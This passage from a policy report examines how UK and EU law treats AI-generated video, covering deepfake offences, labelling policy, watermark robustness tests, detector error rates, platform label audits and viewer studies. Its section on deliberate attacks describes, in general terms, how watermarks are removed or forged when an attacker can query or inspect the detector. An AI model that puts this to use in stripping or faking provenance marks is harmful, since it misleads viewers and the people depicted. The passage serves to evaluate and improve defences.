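The Online Safety Act 2023 puts duties on search engines and on services where users can see one another's content. It has no separate rules for synthetic video. Narayan (2026), a junior technology minister, explained in a written answer of 8 June titled *Artificial Intelligence* that services must tackle content that is illegal or harmful to children, whether or not AI made it.

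The Manchester app is largely outside the Act as long as it only returns clips to the person who asked for them. If the company added a public feed, it would be running a "user-to-user service". It would then have to assess the risk of illegal clips, reduce that risk and take down any it learned about. These duties don't include marking or labelling clips as AI-generated. In an open letter of November 2024, Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Act, explained how the Act's categories apply to generative AI and said that tools capable of generating pornography need highly effective age checks.

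Suppose somebody uses the app to make a video of a bridge collapsing in Leeds and posts it as news. The platform has no general duty to remove it for being false. The poster commits the Act's false communications offence only if they knew the video was false, intended it to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm to its likely audience, and had no reasonable excuse. A prankster seeking views could plausibly deny intending harm. The government expects to complete its full review of the Act between 2028 and 2031, so the review is unlikely to change this soon.

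### Intimate images and the tools that make them

The criminal law is much stricter about sexual deepfakes. In England and Wales it is an offence to share an intimate image of someone without their consent, including a synthetic image that appears to show them. Since 6 February 2026 it has also been an offence to create such an image of an adult, or to ask somebody else to create one. Creating the image is an offence even if the maker never shows it to anyone. Labelling it "AI-generated" is not a defence, because the offences depend on consent. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own laws. Making a realistic indecent image of a child was illegal long before generative AI.

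These offences mainly apply to people who use a generator. The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, targeted the tools themselves. It proposed an offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool designed to create child sexual abuse images, and in January 2026 ministers said they would use the same bill to ban nudification tools. Parliament often lets ministers choose when a new offence starts, so a company should check each offence's start date rather than rely on an announcement.

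A general-purpose video generator is not designed for abuse, but a version fine-tuned on sexual images may well be. The EU's ban is broader because it can also apply to a general-purpose generator without adequate safeguards.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| General duty to mark or label AI video | None |
| Sharing intimate deepfakes (England and Wales) | In force since 31 January 2024 |
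| False communications offence | In force since 31 January 2024 |
| Online Safety Act duties on illegal content | In force since 17 March 2025 |
| Online Safety Act duties to protect children | In force since 25 July 2025 |
| Creating or requesting an intimate deepfake of an adult (England and Wales) | In force since 6 February 2026 |
| Offences aimed at image-generation tools | Check the start date of each offence |
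| Advertising and broadcasting codes | In force |

### Advertising, television and the press

The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) applies the advertising industry's CAP Code to non-broadcast adverts and a similar code to television and radio adverts. Neither code requires advertisers to disclose the use of AI in every case, but both prohibit adverts that materially mislead. The ASA advises advertisers to consider whether an advert would mislead its audience without a disclosure, and whether a disclosure would prevent that.

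An AI label would often not stop an advert from being misleading. If a garden centre used the Manchester app to show its weedkiller clearing a path overnight, it would need evidence that the product worked that well, and a small "AI" label in the corner would not replace that evidence. An invented customer praising the weedkiller would be a problem even if the product worked, because testimonials have to be genuine.

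According to RPC's *Online Advertising Taskforce* (2026), a government progress report in June set out expectations for platforms to support compliance with the CAP Code in more practical ways and adopt clearer governance for AI-generated adverts. The advertising taskforce is separate from the one on AI labelling.

Professional publishers in the UK may need to label generated video, but only where it would otherwise mislead viewers. Ofcom's Broadcasting Code requires television news to be duly accurate and bars factual programmes from materially misleading the audience. A channel that illustrated a report on the Leeds bridge with generated footage would normally have to tell viewers, but a drama could use the same shot without a notice. Newspapers that belong to the press regulator IPSO must take care not to publish misleading images.

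### Politicians and the limits of existing law

In October 2025 a fake video showed George Freeman, a Conservative MP, defecting to Reform UK. Freeman reported it to the Metropolitan Police, who replied that it did not meet the legal test for a crime, according to *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (Mortimer, 2026). Politicians can sue for defamation, but suing is expensive and clips are often posted from anonymous accounts.

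In a recent debate on the Representation of the People Bill, several peers called for a ban on AI-generated fakes of politicians and candidates. The government refused, arguing that there was no "reliable" way of telling what is real online.

This is a good argument against making platforms block every political deepfake automatically. It is a weaker argument against creating an offence, because a court would have to decide only whether one clip was fake, and it could hear from the politician concerned. The Freeman video would have been an easy case. A stronger objection is that a ban could cover satire, as American courts found with California's election law.

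### From the consultation to the taskforce

The government's labelling policy grew out of a dispute over copyright. From 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025, the government consulted on whether AI developers should be free to train on copyright works, and also asked about labelling AI output. It received 11,520 responses. Most came from rights holders and the creative industries, and many repeated or built on template letters, so they are a poor guide to public opinion.

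Respondents broadly agreed with labelling in principle but were more cautious about labelling work that AI had only assisted with. Many wanted the rules to focus on wholly AI-generated content. Some proposed starting with voluntary good practice and regulating if companies ignored it. The government also held four technical working groups in November and December 2025, where some participants warned against labelling every use of AI.

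In March 2026 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published a report on AI, copyright and the creative industries. Wiggin's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* lists its five main recommendations, which include protecting people against unauthorised digital replicas and creating a mandatory transparency framework for British AI developers. Labelling is not among the five, but the report itself has a separate section on it (UK Parliament, 2026).

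The government published its report days later, on 18 March. It proposed to work with industry on best practice for labelling and to keep watching what other countries do. In UK Parliament's *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026), a ministerial statement of the same day, it made two more definite promises:

- a taskforce to propose best practice on labelling, with an interim report in the autumn;
- a consultation on digital replicas in the summer.

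Progress since then has been slow. On 8 June ministers still said they would establish the taskforce. UK Music's *AI and copyright*, a campaign page from the music industry's umbrella body, describes it as established. But Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the culture committee, asked in a letter of 13 October what progress the government had made in setting it up (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She also asked whether the interim report was still due in the autumn, when the consultation would begin, and which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright after a departmental reorganisation. She requested answers by 30 October.

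The government does not appear to have published either the interim report or the consultation by 6 December 2026. The consultation is late. The interim report was due in autumn, so it is late too unless autumn is taken to end at the winter solstice. For now, video providers have no official UK proposals on labelling to follow or object to.

### Why ministers prefer best practice

Ministers see AI as a general-purpose technology that regulators should mostly deal with at the point of use. Asked about mandatory watermarking, Narayan said on 18 March that the government would legislate where needed, based on evidence of serious gaps. This approach suits video generators poorly. An advertising regulator can deal with a misleading advert, but no regulator oversees a private individual who posts a clip of the mayor, and only the maker of the tool can mark the file as it is created.

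Technical difficulties are another reason for delay. The government's research briefing, as summarised by RPC, cited them and left open whether future legislation would make labelling compulsory. Ministers are still exploring detection through the Deepfake Detection Challenge programme. The EU and California have dealt with these difficulties by requiring only what is technically feasible, and Britain could do the same.

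The government also wants to avoid duplicating international work. In a passage of its March report on technical tools for copyright, it predicted that developers would use the same measures in every country, so foreign rules would bring some benefits to the UK. This prediction seems reasonable for marks. The Manchester company has little reason to build a second version of its app without the watermark, so a clip made for a customer in Leeds will probably carry the same watermark as one made for a customer in Lyon.

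The prediction is much less convincing for labels. The EU requires whoever publishes a deepfake to label it, so a British firm addressing only British viewers has no foreign rule to follow. Providers can easily switch off Korea's logo for users in other countries.

The government has started a trial of signed provenance metadata on some official content, which Government Communications' *Content Credentials* announced on 6 October. The metadata should help people recognise a genuine government video, but not identify a fake one.

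### The case for a legal duty

UK Music wants the law to require labels on wholly AI-generated content, so that listeners can make an informed choice and creators get proper recognition. It objects that the taskforce seems to be focusing on best practice instead of legal requirements. Its proposal would be fairly easy to apply to a song or clip generated entirely from a prompt, but it would miss many of the most harmful videos, such as genuine footage of a politician with a cloned voice over it. A labelling duty for video would have to cover substantial alterations too, which would raise the same hard questions about editing that take up much of the European guidance.

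UK Parliament's *AI content labelling* (2026), a motion tabled on 1 June and signed by 31 MPs, asked for a broader duty and called mandatory labelling "straightforward, proportionate, and technically feasible". It cited a KPMG study in which 72 per cent of the UK public were unsure whether they could trust online content. Such motions rarely lead to a debate, and fewer than one in twenty MPs signed this one. The wording is also too optimistic, because ensuring that a label survives several reposts is harder than adding it.

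Young people asked for mandatory labelling at seven events that the government ran alongside its 2026 consultation on children's lives online. Illingworth reports in *The UK Government Asked 14,000 Children About AI. It Ignored Their Answer* that the government's researchers called this the "single most consistent practical demand" at those events. The researchers had not put AI on the agenda. At Newcastle, participants imagined a future headline announcing that AI watermarks were compulsory.

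The 14,000 in Illingworth's title is the number of children and young people who responded to the consultation, not the number who asked for labels. The demand for labels came from the events, so it cannot show what share of young people agree. Still, Illingworth's complaint about the official response is fair. The July response neither accepted nor rejected the idea. It promised lessons about deepfakes, but teaching of the new curriculum starts in September 2028, when someone who was 16 at one of the events will probably have left school.

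Another committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, criticised the wider approach in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September. It described the law on AI as patchy and confused. It objected that large developers can pass liability on to the often weaker organisations that use their systems, and argued that responsibility should sit with whoever is best able to prevent harm. For marking, that is the company that runs the generator.

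### Digital replicas

A digital replica is an AI imitation of a real person's face or voice. The UK has no standalone right to one's image or personality. According to the Law Gazette, people who are replicated have to rely on data protection, defamation, online safety rules and *passing off*, each of which helps only in certain circumstances.

The limits of passing off help explain why performers are dissatisfied. A well-known actor can bring this claim against a business that falsely suggests the actor has endorsed its product. The claim depends on misrepresentation, so a business that wrote "AI imitation, not endorsed" prominently across the advert would have a better defence, even if it used the actor's face to sell the product without permission or payment.

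A personality right would deal with this by making legality depend on consent. Harbottle & Lewis' *UK Government holds off on immediate AI Copyright reform* notes that the government will consider the merits of one. The government found support for stronger protection but no single view on its form, according to Lewis Silkin's *Unfinished works* (2026). The delayed consultation is meant to settle how to prevent harm while allowing legitimate uses.

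At the end of November, Judi Dench, Kate Winslet and Ian McKellen signed an open letter from the actors' union Equity calling for personality rights (Euronews, *Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett among actors urging UK government*, 2026). More than 6,000 people had signed it (Bryant, *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government*, 2026).

If Parliament agreed to require consent, the Manchester company would need a way to check permission before it generated a recognisable person, even if it added a watermark or logo. Parody and news would be the difficult cases, because requiring consent would let public figures veto unflattering videos.

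### Ofcom's four attribution measures

Ofcom's discussion paper *The Attribution Toolkit*, published in July 2025, is the most detailed official British work on the subject. It examines four ways of telling people where content came from: watermarks, provenance metadata, labels and context notes. The paper creates no duties, but the taskforce should take it into account.

Context notes, such as Community Notes on X, are explanations that other people attach to a post. Unlike the other three measures, they need no cooperation from the maker of the tool or the person who posted the clip. They also work on old footage with a false caption, which involves no AI. But they are slow, because somebody has to notice the Leeds clip, write a note and, on X, win agreement from contributors who usually disagree with one another. By then, most of the clip's eventual viewers may already have watched it.

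Ofcom concluded that attribution can help people judge content more critically, but that platforms should not leave users to identify deepfakes on their own. It found that basic edits often remove watermarks. It also wanted notices to explain how AI was used, not just whether it was, because so much content is partly real and partly synthetic.

Ofcom recommended using the measures together, alongside other tools such as automated classifiers and ways for users to report content. In earlier work, Ofcom distinguished deepfakes that demean, defraud or disinform. Attribution can help with fraud and disinformation, which depend on viewers believing the clip. But using all the measures together still does little for the victim of a sexual deepfake, who suffers even if every viewer knows the video is fake.

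### When a British company needs EU marks anyway

A British provider that offers its system in the EU, as the Manchester company does, has to meet the EU's marking standard. The British government accepts that the AI Act applies to systems that UK developers supply there.

A British agency that puts a deepfake advert on an open website should also add an EU label, because people in the EU can be expected to see it. Restricting the video to UK viewers would remove the need for the label, but adding the two-letter label to the corner of the picture is probably easier.

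## Testing whether marks survive and labels inform viewers

Marking rules help only if software can still read the mark when someone checks the video, and labelling rules help only if viewers notice and understand the label. Providers and regulators can test marks by counting how often a detector finds them after people have edited, shared or attacked a video, and how often it flags a video that never had one. They can test labels by showing people labelled and unlabelled clips and asking what they noticed and believed. Researchers have done a good deal of this testing since 2025, although many of the label experiments used still images or text.

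### Compression, cropping and other ordinary edits

In *VideoMarkBench*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared four published watermarks on 1,350 clips from three video generators, including Sora. They tested the watermarks against eight everyday changes, such as compression, cropping, blurring and dropped frames, and four deliberate attacks. They also ran the detectors on genuine YouTube clips to count false positives.

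The four detectors made almost no mistakes on untouched clips, and blurring and dropped frames hardly affected them. But all four began to miss marked clips once compression was strong enough to make the picture visibly worse. A clip that people have forwarded through several messaging apps may well be that compressed and still be watchable. The detectors almost never flagged unmarked clips as marked, even after everyday edits.

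Makers of newer watermarks report good results. *SPDMark* (2025) reports that its detector found every unaltered marked video and, on average, between 94.3 and 100 per cent of altered ones, depending on its settings. At the default settings, it flagged no unmarked videos.

Making a watermark better at surviving one edit can make it worse at surviving another. *Asymmetric Phase Coding Video Watermarking* (2026) describes a watermark that survived ordinary compression, reduced resolution and a change from 30 to 24 frames a second on all three test clips. The detector could read it in only one clip after heavier compression, and in none after cropping. The detector could read a variant in all three clips when 90 per cent of the frame remained after cropping, and in two when 80 per cent remained, but the variant failed when the frame rate changed. Three clips are far too few to give a detection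 rate, but they are enough to show the trade-off.

A provider therefore has to decide which edits matter most for its users. The Manchester company's customers make clips on their phones and are likely to crop them to fit other apps, so a watermark that fails on cropped video would be a poor choice for the company, even if it survives changes in frame rate.

Watermarks have done worse in outside tests than in their makers' own. Ofcom's *How can tech firms help users spot deepfakes?* (2025) draws on three technical evaluations of open-source watermarking tools, in which basic edits often removed the watermark. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) report much stronger results for a version of Google's watermark in *SynthID-Image*, but they work for Google DeepMind and tested images, so a regulator would want its own figures for video.

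There is little public evidence about re-recording, in which somebody films a screen with a phone. Jiang and colleagues did not include it among their twelve alterations, although signatories to the EU Code must test for it. A detection rate for edited files may not hold for re-recorded ones. A provider can fill this gap cheaply by playing a few hundred marked clips on different screens and filming them with different phones.

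### Deliberate attacks

How well a watermark resists attack depends largely on what the attacker can learn about the detector. Jiang and colleagues tested three of their four watermarks against an attacker with full access to the detector's inner workings, and all three failed completely. The attacker could remove the watermark, or forge one on genuine footage, with changes too small to spoil the picture. Forgery required smaller changes than removal, probably because designers train watermarks to resist removal and largely ignore forgery.

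An attacker who could only submit videos and see the results was less successful. They could still remove a watermark with enough attempts, but forging one was much harder.

The European Commission's preference for detectors that run on people's own devices therefore has a drawback, because attackers can get a copy of the detector too. A provider that runs its detector as an online service can hide how it works and limit repeated checks of near-identical clips. A provider that releases its detector as software should test the watermark against someone who has reverse-engineered the detector.

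Detection also depends on how the detector combines results from individual frames. If it reports a watermark whenever a handful of frames contain one, an attacker has to remove the mark from nearly the whole video to escape detection, but can make a genuine clip appear AI-generated by altering a few frames. Requiring a watermark in a majority of frames makes this forgery harder, but the detector may then miss a short synthetic scene inside a long genuine clip. A news organisation worried about false accusations might prefer the majority rule, while a platform looking for hidden synthetic segments might not.

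Visible watermarks take less skill to remove. According to Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025), removal tutorials appeared on YouTube, Reddit and TikTok within a week of OpenAI releasing its Sora app, which put a logo on every video.

### How often detectors flag the wrong video

A false flag can lead people to dismiss genuine footage as fake, so the false-flag rate has to be very low, which small tests cannot establish. *VideoMark* (2025) reports no false flags among 100 unmarked videos in each of its tests, but calculates that the true rate could be as high as 3.7 per cent. By the same formula, a provider would have to test about 3,840 unmarked videos without a false flag to show a rate below 0.1 per cent.

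Suppose a platform receives 10,000 marked videos and 1,000,000 unmarked ones. Its detector finds 95 per cent of the marked videos and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others. That gives 9,500 correct flags and 1,000 false ones, so about 90 per cent of flags are right. The answer changes sharply with the false-flag rate, because unmarked videos outnumber marked ones by a hundred to one:

| False-flag rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
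|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,500 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 10,000 | 49% |
| 3.7% | 9,500 | 37,000 | 20% |

In use, four out of five flags from a detector that passed a test on 100 clean videos could therefore be wrong. Flags also become less reliable when marked videos are rarer. If only 1,000 of the uploads were marked, a detector with the original error rates would give 950 correct flags and 1,000 false ones.

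The advertised false-flag rate may also be wrong. A watermark's pattern depends on a secret key, and designers often average the rate over all possible keys, but a provider uses one key for everything. If nine in ten keys never flag unmarked content and the others flag 10 per cent of it, the average is 1 per cent, but a provider with one of those other keys has a rate of 10 per cent.

Dao, Wu and colleagues found in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) that this happens in practice. They tried 1,000 keys for each of ten watermarks, using up to 10,000 items from each collection of unmarked text or images. One of the ten was VideoSeal, a video watermark that they tested on still images. At an advertised rate of 1 per cent, up to 4.3 per cent of VideoSeal's keys had a real rate above 1.5 per cent, depending on the kind of image.

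A common remedy is to tune the detector on a sample of unmarked content, but this works only if the sample resembles what people later submit. When Dao and colleagues tuned VideoSeal's detector on everyday photographs and tested it on other kinds of image, the share of bad keys rose to as much as 11.7 per cent. Requiring much stronger evidence before each flag eliminated the bad keys, and the detector still found all the marked images. That result may not hold for heavily compressed video, where the watermark is fainter.

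The Manchester company should therefore test the key it actually uses on thousands of unmarked videos of many kinds. If it tested only holiday clips, it would learn little about how the key performs on screen recordings, cartoons or security camera footage.

### What platforms keep and show

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent audit of how platforms handle marked files. On 21 September 2026, the researchers made 17 realistic images and videos with ten popular tools and posted them on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. A day later, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61 per cent), including 20 of the 32 uploads of the eight videos.

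Missing marks explain only a little of the shortfall, since 15 of the 17 files contained signals that free tools could read. OpenAI's and Adobe's tools both attach Content Credentials, but TikTok and YouTube did not label the OpenAI video, and X did not label the Adobe one.

Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded their posts wherever the platform allowed it. Most of the original metadata was gone, but Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could still find their signals. This is good evidence for the EU Code's requirement of two layers, because platforms could read the metadata most easily, but the watermark survived. Only TikTok consistently attached new credentials recording its own AI label.

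Metadata can disappear even before a clip reaches a platform. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes a quick test in which a Sora video kept its Content Credentials when saved in one ordinary way but lost them when saved in another.

Earlier audits found less labelling. The Washington Post uploaded one AI video to eight platforms, according to the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms and failures involving AI. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to open, and all eight platforms stripped the marker. Indicator has run two larger audits, the first in October 2025. The second, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, found that the outcome depended on how the creator made the content, which device uploaded it and which platform received it.

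| Audit | What the auditors uploaded | What the platforms labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | One AI video on eight platforms | 1 of 8 |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 169 (33%) |
| Indicator, 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on five platforms | From 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest to 14% on Instagram |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files on four platforms | 36 of 59 (61%) |

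Labelling seems to be improving, but the audits used different tools and platforms, so the rows do not form a reliable trend. Firmer evidence comes from Indicator's two audits, in which every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share the second time. The audit method also makes a large difference. Instagram labelled 14 per cent of Indicator's images and, a few months later, 82 per cent of Rijsbosch and colleagues' files. Meta may have improved its detection in between, but Indicator used only Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and Rijsbosch and colleagues counted labels that appeared only in the post's description.

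Controlled uploads show what happens to untampered files. To study other people's posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 posts in late August and examined 500 closely. They had found 400 of the 500 by searching for words such as "flood" and "war", and they judged 43 of those 400 to be deepfakes. Only 14 of the 43, or 33 per cent, carried one of the platform's AI labels. The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views.

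The numbers are small, and the researchers identified the deepfakes by eye, so they probably missed the most convincing ones. The platform had labelled five posts in which they saw no clear sign of AI. Unless those labels were mistaken, they gave viewers information that experts could not get by looking.

All of these audits took place before the EU's transition period ended on 2 December and before California's platform duties begin in January. To find out whether the rules work, a regulator could repeat the September uploads in the spring with the same tools and settings.

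### How many generators mark their output

The best survey of providers is rather old and covers images. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used AI image generators and found adequate watermarking in 38 per cent and adequate deepfake labelling in 8 per cent. In September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues found readable signals in the output of nine of the ten tools they tested. That suggests considerable progress, but they chose well-known products, whose makers have the most money and the most to lose. A survey of 50 video generators, including obscure ones and downloadable models, would probably find signals in a lower share.

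Totals published by large companies do not show what share of all AI video carries a mark. Gowal and colleagues reported in 2025 that Google had put SynthID on more than ten billion images and video frames. *Dream machine* (2026), a report on the creative economy, gives a total of more than 100 billion items by May 2026.

A newly introduced watermark also takes time to appear in circulation. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) describes a check of 200 images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 that people had posted on X. OpenAI's tool found SynthID in 36 of them, or 18 per cent, and in none of the non-AI images. Every image had lost its C2PA metadata. Most of the other 164 images had no watermark because OpenAI was still introducing it. The 18 per cent figure is therefore not a survival rate, since it also depends on how many images OpenAI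 had marked. A sound test of survival starts with files that the tester knows were marked.

### Whether viewers notice labels

In Ofcom research published in July 2025, 85 per cent of British adults supported AI labels on online platforms, but only 34 per cent had ever seen one. The second figure should have risen since, because the research was published before any of the main rules took effect. It also depends on memory, and some people may have scrolled past labels without noticing them.

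Interviews in *Signals of Provenance* (2025) show how that can happen with video. One participant was so absorbed in a short clip that they didn't look at the information around it until it ended. Blind participants could not easily listen to a screen reader and the video at the same time. A handful of interviews cannot show how common these problems are, but they support South Korea's preference for a logo that stays on screen and its requirement to consider users' physical abilities.

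Placement on the platform can make a label even harder to notice. Only 60 per cent of the AI labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found on Instagram were directly visible, compared with 82 per cent on YouTube. Viewers had to open the description to find the rest.

People may also stop noticing labels that they see constantly, as European broadcasters warned. *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (2026) makes the same argument by analogy with computer security warnings, which people quickly learn to ignore with repetition. The comparison is plausible, but it is not a test of AI labels. A platform could test this by measuring whether people who have seen hundreds of labels still remember the latest one.

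Viewers cannot easily make up for a label they miss. CESS, a social science research centre at Nuffield College, Oxford, describes an experiment in which researchers warned people that one of five videos was altered. Of those warned, 78 per cent still could not pick it out, so a general warning that fakes exist is a poor substitute for a label on the particular clip. Asking a chatbot is not much better. According to The Decoder, ChatGPT failed to recognise 92 per cent of fake videos made with Sora in tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. In the same tests, responses included a statement that the chatbot could not detect AI content only 2.5 per cent of the time for ChatGPT, 10 per cent for Gemini and 13 per cent for Grok.

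### Whether labels change what people believe

Labels reduce belief in false claims only slightly, and they have side effects. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 24 imitation social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Half the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones, and half the claims in each set were true. One group saw no labels, a second saw "AI-Generated" in the corner of every AI image, and a third saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts. Participants judged whether each claim was true.

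| Post | Effect of having labels |
|---|---|
| AI image, false claim | More people rejected the claim |
| AI image, true claim | Fewer people believed the claim |
| Human-made image, false claim | Fewer people rejected the claim |
| Human-made image, true claim | No clear difference |

People judged a false claim correctly 84.9 per cent of the time when its AI image was labelled, compared with 82.1 per cent when it was not. Across all the posts, however, participants who saw labels were very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They seem to have treated the label as a judgement of whether the claim was true, although it describes only how the image was made.

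This supports Senator Becker's argument that visible labels make unlabelled content look authentic. The effect was small, though, and it could be larger or smaller in a real feed. The researchers told participants to look for false claims, which makes people more careful than they are when browsing. Half the images were AI-generated, so labels were also far more common than in most people's feeds. Nobody knows whether video would give the same result.

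Other experiments had broadly similar results. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a label on a written article with a high-quality probability sample of British adults, whereas most such studies rely on volunteers. The label made the article seem less accurate but had limited broader effects. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by people. Telling readers that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only when they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Social media feeds mix human and AI content, so labels may affect trust more there than in an experiment where everything comes from one source.

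*Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues, 2024) reports the most encouraging result for video. The researchers showed 204 people videos of President Biden with labels stating whether his words were real or fake. Participants later correctly remembered 93.8 per cent of the deepfakes as fake, but only 84.2 per cent of the real clips as real. This suggests viewers can remember what a label says, at least for a while. However, the researchers also labelled the genuine videos, which hardly any feed does. People who disliked Biden did better, possibly because they examined his statements more critically.

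### Viewers who know the video is fake

Viewers can believe a label saying that a video is fake and still judge the person in it by what the video shows. Clark and Lewandowsky tested this in three experiments, whose design and analysis they had registered in advance, in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*. Participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral transgression, and some were first warned that it was fake. In the first two experiments, the deepfake showed a fictional local politician speaking for a minute in a bar, apparently unaware that his words would become public.

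The experiments involved 175, 275 and 223 people. According to a summary by OwnYourAI, a consultancy, many people who saw the warning still relied on the video when judging whether the man was guilty, including some who said they believed the warning and knew the video was fake.

This is a serious problem for rules that rely on disclosure as the remedy. The warning in the experiments was more explicit than the two letters in the corner of the screen that satisfy the EU Code, and viewers received it before the video began. A small icon would probably be less effective. But participants knew nothing else about John Carter. People who have followed a real politician for years have other evidence to weigh against a fake confession, and on a real feed they can scroll past a labelled clip.

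Research on political deepfakes gives some support to both views. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports on a study in which deepfakes reduced support for the politicians they targeted, even among viewers who suspected the footage was fake, and fact-checks did not fully repair the damage. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) found in an experiment with 443 participants that homemade political deepfakes could plant false memories of invented scandals, but were not consistently more effective than plain text. A follow-up with 300 people found no lasting measurable change in their beliefs or memories after a proper debriefing.

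A debriefing gives people far more information than a label, so the debriefing result doesn't necessarily contradict Clark and Lewandowsky's. It suggests that explaining what really happened can undo harm that a label saying only "AI" cannot. That fits Ofcom's call for notices that explain how AI was used.

A provider or regulator testing a label should ask viewers more than whether the video was AI-generated. If 95 per cent answer correctly but think worse of the person shown, the label has informed them without protecting that person. A good test would show people a realistic feed that mixes labelled and unlabelled clips and true and false claims, and would include a comparison group that never saw the deepfake. It would question the same people again a week or two later, when they may remember what the deepfake showed better than they remember the label.

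### What imperfect marks can still do

The strongest reply to this pessimism is that marks are useful even if they miss some fakes. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, accept that watermarks are unreliable proof of where a single item came from. They propose using watermarks instead to measure how much synthetic content is entering a platform, much as epidemiologists test wastewater to track a disease without testing every resident.

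The arithmetic supports them. The platform in the earlier example has 10,500 flags and cannot tell which 1,000 are wrong. But if it knows its detector's error rates, it can subtract the false flags it expects, allow for the marked videos the detector misses, and correctly estimate that about 1 per cent of uploads are marked. It could follow that share from month to month, or compare election news with cookery videos. The estimate depends on accurate error rates. If the detector flagged 1 per cent of unmarked videos but the platform believed the figure was 0.1 per cent, its estimate would nearly double. The method also cannot count synthetic videos without marks, so a fall in the share might only mean that people had moved to other generators.

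Marks also help when people use AI carelessly, which is common. Of the 141 posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues identified as AI-generated or computer-rendered, 31 still had a visible watermark or similar notice in the picture, which anyone determined to deceive would have removed. Either such a notice or a platform label appeared on 58 per cent of the 141 posts. The share was lower, between 20 and 50 per cent depending on the platform, for posts found through searches on subjects such as war and elections. Somebody who makes a flood video as a joke and leaves the marks in place can mislead thousands of people once others repost it. Automatic labels can reduce that harm, even if they do nothing about professional fraudsters.

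Finally, marks help platforms sort uploads by how strong the evidence is that they are AI-generated. YouTube now has a system that looks for AI video without relying only on marks. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, creators can remove a label that this system applied, but not one based on more reliable signals. A film-maker can therefore remove the system's label from genuine footage that looks synthetic, but a clip that arrives with valid credentials from an AI generator keeps its label.

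## Checking compliance: authorities, penalties and enforcement so far

Even a provider with good test results may have to show them to an authority, and the penalties for breaking the rules vary widely. In the EU, a regulator can inspect a company, order changes and impose fines that can reach billions of euros for the largest firms. California has to go to court to impose its penalty of $5,000 a day. South Korea's science ministry can fine a company at most 30 million won (about $20,000) and has put off nearly all fines until at least January 2027.

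### The AI Office and the national authorities

The European Commission's AI Office supervises a video service if the same company or group of companies developed both the service and the general-purpose model underneath it. Under the AI Act as amended in July, it also supervises any AI system that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. A few exceptions, such as systems that police forces provide, hardly matter for video. National market surveillance authorities supervise almost everyone else.

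Google's video tools therefore come under the AI Office, because Google builds them on its own models. The Manchester app does too if its model counts as general-purpose, which depends partly on how much computing power was used to train it. The Madrid studio uses the Zurich laboratory's model, so it comes under the Spanish authority, unless it retrained the model so heavily that the result legally counts as a new model.

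National authorities usually enforce the labelling rules, because the AI Office supervises deployers only if they belong to the same corporate group as the provider. Suppose the Lisbon travel agency uses a Google tool to generate its video of a fisherman and posts it without a label, and the file also lacks a machine-readable mark. The AI Office would take up the missing mark with Google, and a Portuguese authority would take up the missing label with the agency.

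If a national authority suspects that a provider supervised by the AI Office is breaking the rules, it can send the Office a reasoned request to investigate. The Office then has four months to say whether it will act and, if not, why. Most of a video's viewers will have seen it by then, so the procedure is useful mainly for getting faulty video generators fixed.

### Countries without an authority

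Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and most missed the deadline. The Future of Life Institute counted them on 17 June 2026:

| Position in June 2026 | Number | Member states |
|---|---|---|
| Both required authorities named | 9 | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| One named, or plans announced | 12 | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
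| None named | 6 | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

This count is only a rough guide to who can enforce the video rules, because one of the two required authorities oversees the bodies that certify high-risk products and has no role in marking or labelling. Spain is in the middle row because it had not settled that authority's appointment, although it has had an AI supervisory agency since 2023.

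Denmark is in the top row because of a law that took effect in August 2025, but that law probably covers only parts of the AI Act other than the transparency rules. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a Danish newspaper report from 6 August, quotes the responsible ministry as still working on who would supervise the transparency rules. A bill to settle the matter had lapsed because of the March election. Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, told the paper that a citizen who discovers an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain.

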